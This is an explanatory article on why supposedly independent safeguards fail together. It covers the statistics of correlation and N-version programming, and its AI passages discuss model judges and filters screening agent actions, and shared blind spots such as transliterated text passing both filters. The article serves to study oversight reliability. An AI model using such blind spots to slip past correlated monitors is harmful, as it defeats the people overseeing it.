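# Correlated failure across supposedly independent human, model and sensor checks

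## What makes checks independent, and what is lost when they are not?

Correlated failure is the tendency of several safeguards to fail on the same cases. Power stations, hospitals and software companies pass important work through several safeguards in a row, expecting one to catch what another misses. The protection this gives depends on how good each safeguard is and whether they fail together. Reliability engineers have long studied this problem as common-cause failure. It now matters to many more organisations because they use language models both to do work and to approve it.

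Suppose a water company has an AI system write its daily report on the chlorine level at a treatment plant. Before the report goes out, a second language model, acting as a *model judge*, compares it with the plant's logs and approves or rejects it. An engineer then reviews the report, and finally a program compares the stated chlorine level with an automatic measurement from an analyser on the outflow pipe. The judge, the engineer and the measurement are each a *check* (or layer), meaning any person, model, program or instrument that can stop or flag a bad case before it does harm. Together they form a *stack*, and a bad report gets out only if every check misses it.

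A *miss* is a bad case that a check lets through, which here means a report that wrongly describes the water as safe. A *false alarm* is a good case that a check stops or flags. Any one of the three checks can raise a false alarm, but a bad report gets through only if all three miss it. A check's miss rate is the share of bad cases it misses, and the *joint miss rate* of the stack is the share of bad cases that all its checks miss.

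Two checks have *independent errors* if knowing that one has failed gives no information about whether the other has. Suppose the engineer misses one bad report in ten. Her errors are independent of the judge's only if she also misses one in ten of the bad reports that the judge approved. This is a demanding condition, because the bad reports that got past the judge must be no harder for her to catch than other bad reports.

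### The multiplication argument

If the checks are independent, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. Suppose the judge, the engineer and the measurement each miss 10% of bad reports. Out of 1,000 bad reports, the judge misses 100, the engineer misses 10 of those, and the measurement misses 1 of those 10, so the joint miss rate is 0.1%.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives the same rule for the protective systems of CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. If harm occurs only when several barriers all fail, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their failure probabilities. Builders of AI systems reason in the same way. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the layers around AI agents (models that act through software tools) fail independently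 enough for the rule to apply. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules screen each action an agent proposes, one or more model judges assess it, and sometimes a human reviews it. If they fail independently, a rule layer that misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%. Yang found that multiplying the miss rates gave a nearly right prediction for the rules and the judge, but one several times too low for two judges.

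Using several independent checks is appealing partly because many weak checks can substitute for one strong one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all of them fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the single technique fails.

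### What one common cause does to the arithmetic

Real stacks of checks usually lie somewhere between those extremes, and even a little dependence makes it much more likely that all the checks fail together. In a variant of the three-check example, a *common cause* (one fault, condition or act) defeats all three checks at once in 2% of bad cases, and their errors are independent in the other 98%. Each check's overall miss rate is still 10%, so testing the checks one at a time would show no change.

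The miss rate *q* outside the common cause must then satisfy 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.0816. All three checks miss a bad case either because the common cause is present or because three separate errors happen to coincide:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

The joint miss rate is about 2.05%, some twenty times the 0.1% we get by multiplying the separate miss rates. Out of 10,000 bad reports, 205 get out instead of 10. Sakharov uses the two-barrier version of this formula to make the point that even a modest common cause can dominate the total when the separate failure probabilities are small.

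| Checks in the stack | Joint miss rate, independent errors | Joint miss rate, 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

The joint miss rate in the right-hand column has a floor. Adding any number of checks that are as good as the others and open to the same common cause would barely lower it. Better checks of the same sort do not help much either, since halving *q* for all three lowers the rate only to 2.01%. Halving the frequency of the common cause, with *q* unchanged, lowers it to 1.05%, so money spent on reducing the common cause achieves much more here than money spent on the checks.

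In the example, the engineer misses 10% of bad reports overall, but about 27% of those the judge has already missed. The measurement then fails on about 77% of the bad reports that both have missed, because a report that gets past both is probably one that the measurement cannot catch.

Separate miss rates don't show how often checks fail together. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad cases can have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0%, if their misses never coincide, to 10%, if they always do. Only a record of how the checks perform on the same cases can narrow that range.

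### Separate owners, vendors and rooms

The water company's three checks can all confirm a wrong figure without influencing one another. The judge comes from a different vendor than the model that writes the report, the engineer works in another department, and the analyser sits in a locked cabinet beside the pipe. But if sediment clogs the narrow line that carries water to the analyser, the analyser keeps measuring stale water. Its readings go into the plant's logs, the AI system writes the report from those logs, and the judge and the engineer compare the report with the same logs.

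The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the company's answer as a tempting mistake. Checks are causally independent if they do not affect one another. The multiplication argument requires probabilistic independence, which means that the failure of one check gives no information about the others. Causally independent checks can lack this property, because a shared cause correlates their results even if the checks never interact.

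Organisational separation is a weak guide to independence. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, defines independent verification as work by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organisations can meet all three requirements and still miss the same errors because they license the same model or train their own models on the same public data. Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a pair of checks, so the same reviewer may be independent of one author and correlated with another. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that models from one family will fail together when they write software, defend it and test it. This is still a hypothesis, because existing measurements cover pairs of programs and pairs of models, not all three roles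 at once.

Separate rooms and hardware remove some common causes of failure. A wall between two pumps keeps one fire from destroying both, but it doesn't protect them from the loss of a shared power supply or from a maintenance procedure that is wrong for both. Sakharov therefore distinguishes redundancy, where more than one element can do the job, from independence, where the failure of one element does not make the failure of another much more likely. At the Large Hadron Collider, instruments that measure quite different physical quantities may all depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. Independence has to be judged for a particular kind of failure, since two barriers that are independent in a fire may not be independent when there is a software error.

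### Condorcet's theorem

A stack gives every check a veto, but organisations that use several model judges often let them vote instead. They usually justify this with a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Under the theorem, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if the members' errors are independent and each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% with 101.

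Jury theorems depend mostly on the independence condition, which voters seldom meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what jurors share even when they vote in secret: witnesses, language, concepts, and the noise or heat in the room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. If misleading evidence fools every juror in 5% of trials, the majority cannot be right more than 95% of the time, however many jurors there are.

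Jurors' errors might be independent among trials that share the same common causes, such as equally good evidence, but this does not rescue the theorem. In trials with a convincing lying witness, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. According to the encyclopedia entry, larger groups may well do better overall, but very large ones do not become infallible. The same doubt applies to panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the case for such panels to Condorcet's reasoning and reports that judges from seven model families were far from independent.

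### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Engineers call the deliberate use of several safeguards *defence in depth*. For nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels: prevention of abnormal operation, control of it when it occurs, safety systems for accidents, management of severe accidents, and emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, and the agency calls their independence a key element. It also names hazards that can break that independence, such as a fire, flood or earthquake, which can start an accident and disable the means of coping with it at the same time.

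Fukushima is the best-known example. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, judged that the plant's engineered systems held up remarkably well, even well beyond the conditions they were designed for, until the tsunami overwhelmed them. Designers had relied on the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even when any one of its components fails. The criterion does not cover common-cause failures like this one, in which a single event disables many components at once. The agency's later guidance, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), still calls for stronger independence between levels of defence. It adds that small modular reactors may be more prone to common-cause failure because several units can share a site, a control room or a reactor pool.

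The popular image of this idea comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error* (2000), he compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some readers attribute the alignment to chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, for example, describes holes that open and close at random until they form a line. On that reading, multiplying the defences' failure probabilities would be the right way to calculate the risk.

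Reason's own account does not fit that reading well. He writes that mishaps are far from random and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Some holes come from what he calls active failures, the slips and violations of people at work. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor design, which managers and designers create long before an accident. One latent condition can open holes in several slices at once, and so can one active failure. At Chernobyl, as Reason recounts, the operators switched off successive safety systems.

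AI developers have adopted both the term "defence in depth" and the image of stacked slices. Dung and Mai cite Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those who appeal to the idea, and ask whether the slices differ enough. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training methods shared almost all their weak points. The analysis is a conceptual argument that Dung and Mai call exploratory, but they are right to ask under what conditions all the techniques in a proposed stack would fail.

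### Four routes to joint failure

For stacks that combine people, models and instruments, the common causes fall under four headings.

- *Shared training data:* models that learned from the same material tend to acquire the same errors, so a model judge may accept the very mistake that the writing model is prone to make.
- *Shared blind spots:* checks of any origin can be unable to recognise the same kind of bad case, as when neither the filter on an AI system's input nor the filter on its output can parse transliterated Telugu, an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).
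- *One manipulation that reaches every check:* an attacker who corrupts a document, a sensor or a body of training data can deceive every check that depends on it.
- *Mutual deference:* each check lowers its own effort, or drops its own judgement, because it trusts the others.

Manipulation makes past records a poor guide, because a common cause that turned up in 2% of ordinary bad cases may turn up in nearly all bad cases once someone is looking for it. Mutual deference can be created by adding a check. Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly worried that guards may each slacken because others are on duty. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons why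 more guards can mean less security.

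## How is dependence between checks measured?

Two accurate checks agree often even when their errors are independent, because both are usually right, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether they are independent. Suppose the water company tries its model judge and its engineer on the same 1,000 bad reports, and each misses 100. If their errors are independent, both catch 810 of the reports and both miss 10, so they agree on 82%. Two independent checks that each miss 1% agree about 98% of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that, for people and programs that classify images, a count of agreements means little unless it is compared with the count expected by chance.

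Raw agreement also changes little when two checks miss more of the same reports. In the right-hand column below, the judge and the engineer still miss 100 reports each, but more of their misses coincide.

| Out of 1,000 bad reports | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 10 | 46 |
| Only the judge misses | 90 | 54 |
| Only the engineer misses | 90 | 54 |
| Both catch | 810 | 846 |
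| Agreement | 82% | 89.2% |

Agreement rises by about seven percentage points, while the number of bad reports that get past both checks more than quadruples.

### The phi coefficient

To compare errors directly, write down a 1 for each bad case a check misses and a 0 for each one it catches. The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two such records. It is 0 when the errors are uncorrelated, positive when the checks miss the same cases more often than chance would produce, and negative when they do so less often. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

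phi = (joint miss rate − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The top line is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the product of the separate rates. Rearranging the formula shows what a given phi costs:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + phi × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checks each have a 10% miss rate and the phi coefficient between their misses is 0.4, their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%, compared with 1% if they were independent. This is the correlated errors case in the table.

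The same phi increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checks are better. If both miss rates are 1%, a phi of 0.4 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.41%, roughly forty times the 0.01% expected if the checks were independent. Small values of phi matter too. The common cause in the earlier example, which defeated every check in 2% of bad cases, produces a phi of only 0.18 between any two checks.

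For a stack, phi should be calculated from bad cases only. Yang keeps misses and false alarms apart because one check is enough to raise a false alarm. If the judge and the engineer each wrongly stop 10% of good reports, the company loses 19% of its good reports when those errors are independent and 15.4% when their phi is 0.4. Correlation therefore makes a stack miss more bad cases but stop fewer good ones, and a single figure for both would hide this.

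Unequal miss rates limit how high phi can go. Suppose the judge misses 2% of bad reports and the engineer misses 20%. Even if she misses every report the judge misses, she also misses another 18% that the judge catches, so the two records cannot match. When *p*₁ is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible phi is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)))

which is 0.29 here. A phi of 0.29 could thus mean a modest correlation between two equally good checks, or that the engineer adds nothing at all to the judge. Yang reports phi both as it stands and as a fraction of its maximum for this reason.

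### Stacks in which one catch is enough

Phi describes one pair, and its scale is not easy to translate into protection. Yang proposes a measure that applies to a stack of any size. *Multiplication-equivalent layers* are the number of independent layers that would give the joint miss rate observed, if each had the stack's geometric mean miss rate (for two checks, the square root of the product of their miss rates):

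multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

For the judge and the engineer with a phi of 0.4, this is ln(0.046) / ln(0.10), or 1.34, so the two checks give the company about as much protection as one and a third independent checks. The figure would be 2 if their errors were independent, and higher than 2 if they missed the same reports less often than expected by chance.

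The figure is lowest when the other checks miss everything that the best check misses. This floor is 1 if all the miss rates are equal, and higher if they are not. With miss rates of 2% and 20% the floor is 1.42, so a score of 1.42 would look like a useful gain even though the engineer caught nothing the other check missed. In an extreme case from Yang's data, a blocklist of 50 text patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions. Paired with a model judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, which looks close to independence, but the floors for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88. Yang therefore prints the floor beside every score.

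The score also doesn't show how good the checks are. Two independent checks that each miss half of all bad cases count as two full layers, but together they let a quarter of bad cases through. Anyone deciding whether a stack is safe enough needs the joint miss rate. The number of layers helps explain why that rate is higher than the product of the checks' individual miss rates.

### The beta factor and its successors

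Reliability engineers usually work from the causes of failure. The *beta factor* (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components in its group. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for its risk analysts, divides a component's total failure probability *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a common-cause part, β*Q*.

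In the earlier example, the common cause accounts for 2 percentage points of each check's 10% miss rate, so β is 0.2. The chance that three such checks all fail is about 0.08³ + 0.02, or 2.05%, the same as before.

This calculation assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. That is often too pessimistic, since a bad batch of valves may include only two of the three in a system. According to the NRC, the companies that run American nuclear plants have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed models, though it remains useful when data are scarce. One replacement, the Multiple Greek Letter model, keeps β and adds a second parameter for the chance that a cause shared by two components also affects a third.

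The NRC's own plant models use *alpha factors*. In a group of three components, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of failure events that disable exactly one, two or three of them. The chance that all three fail is

(α₁*Q*)³ + 1.5 × α₁*Q* × α₂*Q* + α₃*Q*

The terms cover three separate failures at the same time, a shared failure of two components alongside a separate failure of the third, and a single cause that disables all three. If *Q* is 10% and the alpha factors are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability that all three fail is about 1.17%. One failure in five has a shared cause, as in the beta-factor calculation, but all three components fail together little more than half as often because some shared causes disable only two of them.

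Analysts estimate alpha factors by counting real failures, which requires decades of records. The NRC's handbook draws on 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021. Only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units, so under the handbook, analysts multiply the factors by 0.1 for dependence across units until better estimates exist. Analysts previously assumed the same dependence across units as within one, which overstated the risk.

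### Majority votes

If checks vote, their errors on good cases count as well as their errors on bad ones, and phi should come from each voter's whole record of right and wrong answers. *Effective votes* are the number of uncorrelated voters that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. Kohli calculates them with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean phi)

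Here *k* is the number of voters and the mean is over all pairs. The formula comes from the variance of an average, in this case the share of voters who are wrong. Uncorrelated errors partly cancel, so this share varies less from case to case as the panel grows. If every voter has the same error rate and every pair the same phi, correlation makes that variance 1 + (*k* − 1) × phi times as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors. Dividing *k* by this factor gives the size of an uncorrelated panel with the same variance.

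The mean phi in Kohli's main test of model judges was 0.391. At that value, nine voters amount to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows with the same mean phi, the number approaches a ceiling of 1 / (mean phi), or about 2.6. A hundred voters would amount to only 2.52 effective votes.

Pairs of real voters are not all equally correlated, and phi in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli checked the result with a method that does not assume equal correlations. It divides *k* by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise phis. That eigenvalue ranges from 1 for uncorrelated voters to *k* for identical ones. The method gave 2.16, so the simpler formula's assumption of equal correlations made little difference in this case.

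### Two stacks with the same correlations

Phi and effective votes depend only on how pairs of checks fail, which does not determine how often all the checks fail together. In both stacks below, each of the three checks misses 100 of 1,000 bad cases and each pair has 46 misses in common, so phi is 0.4 for every pair.

| | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that no check misses | 792 | 837 |
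| Cases that exactly one check misses | 162 | 27 |
| Cases that exactly two checks miss | 0 | 135 |
| Cases that all three checks miss | 46 | 1 |
| Effective votes | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.34 | 3.00 |
| Bad cases approved if one catch is enough | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Bad cases approved by majority vote | 4.6% | 13.6% |

In stack A, any bad case that two checks miss is also missed by the third, so the third check adds nothing to any pair. In stack B, when two checks miss a bad case, the third nearly always catches it. If one catch is enough to stop a bad case, stack B performs exactly as well as three independent checks, even though every pair of its checks is correlated. If the majority decides, stack B does worse than stack A because it has so many cases in which two wrong checks outvote the correct one. Three independent checks would approve 2.8% of bad cases by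 majority.

The choice of measure depends on how the organisation combines its checks. If one catch is enough, the relevant measure is the joint miss rate, which can be conveniently expressed as multiplication-equivalent layers. For a vote, effective votes indicate roughly how much a larger panel could help, but the majority's error rate still has to be measured directly, because effective votes don't distinguish the two stacks here, which both have 1.67. A table of how many cases defeat no check, one check, two checks and so on contains everything needed for either purpose. In Kohli's version of that table, all nine judges are wrong on 5.1% of items, which can't be worked out from pairwise averages. Yang recommends using pairwise figures to choose candidates for a stack and then measuring the assembled stack.

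### Comparing two models

A developer may also want to know how alike two models are before deciding whether one should check the other. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced to compare image-recognition networks with people, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both checks are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that independent errors would produce given the two accuracies. Subtracting expected from observed agreement, then dividing by one minus expected agreement, gives (0.892 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.4, for the judge and the engineer. This equals their phi, as it always does when two checks have the same miss rate.

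Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to show that networks of different designs shared more errors with one another than people did. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of their experiments, one with line drawings and one with images whose shape and texture conflicted. They caution that similar errors do not prove that two systems work in the same way, although systems that do should make similar errors.

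Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as a rate of copying. If two classifiers are equally accurate, a value of 0.4 is what one would see if one of them copied the other's result on 40% of cases and answered independently on the rest. In the worked example, when the judge misses a report, the engineer would copy the miss 40% of the time and independently miss 10% of the remaining 60%, so she would miss 46% of the reports that the judge misses.

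If the accuracies differ, error consistency can no longer be read exactly as copying, and its maximum, like phi's, is below 1. If the judge misses 2% and the engineer 20%, error consistency is only 0.15 even when the engineer also misses everything the judge misses. Differences in accuracy can therefore make two models look dissimilar even when the less accurate one makes every mistake the better one makes.

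Error consistency has another limitation when questions have more than two possible answers, because it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this with *CAPA*, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same general form:

CAPA = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the observed agreement, now calculated from the probabilities that each model assigns to the possible answers. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.

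*C* is the agreement expected by chance:

*C* = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and *n* is the number of options in a question. The last factor follows from assuming that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so they rarely choose the same wrong one.

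Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with complete confidence. Both get the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong, so their error consistency is 1. If they also choose the same wrong answers, CAPA is 1 as well. If they choose different wrong answers every time, the observed agreement *A* is 0.80, the agreement expected by chance *C* is about 0.653, and CAPA falls to 0.42.

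Using probabilities also avoids overstating small differences between models. If one model gives "yes" a 51% probability and another gives it 49%, their final answers to a yes-or-no question differ even though they nearly agree. When a developer cannot obtain probabilities, Goel and colleagues allow CAPA to treat each model's chosen answer as certain. For yes-or-no questions, CAPA then becomes ordinary error consistency, because there is only one wrong answer.

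CAPA's extra detail matters little for a stack of checks that each approve or reject. If a judge and an engineer both approve a bad report, it is released even if their reasons differ. The detail matters more in a vote among several possible answers, where the right answer can still get the most votes if the wrong votes are split.

### What the record can support

All these measures need the checks' results on the same cases, and good checks produce few misses to compare. Among 1,000 bad cases, three independent checks that each miss 10% should all miss the same case about once, so one more shared miss by chance would double their measured joint miss rate.

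Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a sample of the same size from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. In their simulations, intervals for error consistency were still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and wider for very accurate classifiers. When they applied the method to two published benchmarks, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise.

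A small test of two very accurate checks may also make them look more independent than they are. If one check makes no errors in the sample, error consistency is zero however often the other fails. Klein and colleagues found that estimates of it for very accurate classifiers tended to fall below the true value when there were few cases.

A record with no joint misses is weaker evidence than it appears. Across the 129 dangerous actions in one of Yang's collections, no model judge missed an action that the rules also missed. A pair of checks with a true joint miss rate of 2% would still produce such a record about 7% of the time. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers then has only a lower bound, because the observed joint miss rate is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Yang also tried to show that the rules and the judges were close enough to independent to count as such.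 For three of the four pairs, 560 dangerous actions were too few to show this even if the two checks were independent.

The result also depends on what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human for review instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses, and its phi with each of the other judges was noticeably higher under the stricter rule. Counting referrals as catches is right only if someone reviews them well, so a company without such a reviewer should count them all as misses.

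## Why do separately built checks fail on the same cases?

Long before anyone used a model judge, software engineers were asking whether separate work produces independent errors. The question arose with *N-version programming*, a technique from the late 1970s in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting one another. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority's output. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct versions outvote the faulty one.

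Industry soon adopted the idea. Airbus ran two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310 airliner, and Swedish State Railways ran two to control signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement turned the signals red. Some supporters also expected to save money, because each version should need less testing if the others could outvote it when it was wrong. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. All this assumed that the versions would fail independently, or nearly so.

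### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 simulated radar echoes as points on a plane and checks them against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

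The students all wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Their specification came from an earlier experiment that had exposed its ambiguities. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed.

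Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on just under 1%.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate and calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by coincidence:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the 27 versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is the product of their success rates, and the probability that exactly one fails follows from the same rates. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 in a million. The actual number was 1,255, which is some 100 standard deviations too high, since the standard deviation expected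 by chance is about 11.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain the pattern. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

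Based on the counts in the table, a majority vote among three versions would still fail less often than a single version, on about 37 inputs in a million compared with 702, averaged over every possible trio. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail on only about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that reliability varied widely between trios, and some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

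### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the technique's inventors, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment.

The critics argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing. A programmer with more than ten years' professional experience also made faults that coincided with those of a student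 with none.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA study in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But identical faults are not the same as coincident failures, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the study had tested independence. They added that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Another objection concerned the definition of failure. If most versions are wrong in different ways, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Detection is enough for a railway signal, which can turn red, but not for a system that has to keep working.

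The best evidence against Knight and Leveson's critics is a later NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities. It used a development method close to UCLA's, one of the critics took part, and it also found that the versions did not fail independently. Nobody had run a controlled comparison, so it remained unknown whether stricter development makes failures less correlated. Knight and Leveson claimed only that versions had not failed independently on their particular problem, and that nobody should rely on independence for very high reliability. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates required of life-critical systems, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently.

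### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how people who never communicate can produce correlated failures. They consider all the programs that different programmers might write to a specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on it. This share is the *difficulty* of the case, meaning how likely a typical check is to fail on it, whoever built the check.

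Suppose two programs come from this population at random. On one particular input, the failure of one gives no information about the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In use, however, the inputs vary, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ(*x*)² over all of them. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

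Multiplying the checks' average failure rates gives only (mean of θ)², where θ is the difficulty of a case. This underestimates the rate of joint failure by exactly the variance of θ, so it is right only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with θ = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. A single version then fails on 6.8% of cases.

| Out of 1,000 cases | 900 easy cases | 100 hard cases | Total | Total if independent |
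|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 18 | 50 | 68 | 68 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.4 | 25 | 25.4 | 4.6 |
| Three versions all fail | 0.01 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.3 |

Two versions fail together on about 2.5% of cases, compared with the 0.46% expected if their failures were independent across all cases. When one version fails, the chance that the case is hard rises from 10% to 74%, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 6.8% to 37%. The phi coefficient between their failures is 0.33, although their failures on any single case are independent.

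Making every case fairly easy doesn't restore independence, because the correlation depends on how much difficulty varies between cases. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most a tenth of programs fail on any other input. A majority vote still needs 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half the population of programs fails, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

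The formula describes an average over many pairs of programs, and a particular pair may fail together less often than independence predicts. A company therefore can't use the theory to predict how its own two checks will behave, but the theory does show that building them separately, the usual reason for assuming independence, doesn't justify that assumption.

### Building checks by different methods

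Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from different development methods. Engineers call this *forced diversity*: a manager tells the teams to use different languages, tools or ways of testing, instead of hoping that they will differ by themselves. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

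joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the table below, 10% of cases are hard for each method, with the same difficulties as in the last example, and only the overlap between the two sets of hard cases changes.

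| Cases that are hard for method B | Covariance | Joint failure rate, one version from each method |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for method A | 0.0207 | 2.54% |
| Unrelated to those for method A | 0 | 0.46% |
| Never the same as for method A | −0.0023 | 0.23% |

There is little experimental support for the negative covariance in the bottom row. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in the data from the 1986 experiment, and that the only negative example came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. But a positive covariance can still be smaller than the variance within one method. If one catch is enough and the methods are equally good, the best plan is to spread the versions as evenly as possible across the methods, so five versions from three methods would be split two, two and one.

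That advice does not carry over to majority votes, where mixing methods can make the result worse. The methods are also seldom equally good, and a method with different weak points may still do worse than A on A's hard cases. Separation also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

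Managers also need to know which differences matter. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They compared the benefit of a majority vote among five versions with the benefit it would have had if the versions failed independently.

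| What the five versions had in common | Share of the possible gain, all the same | Share of the possible gain, at least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24% | 44% |
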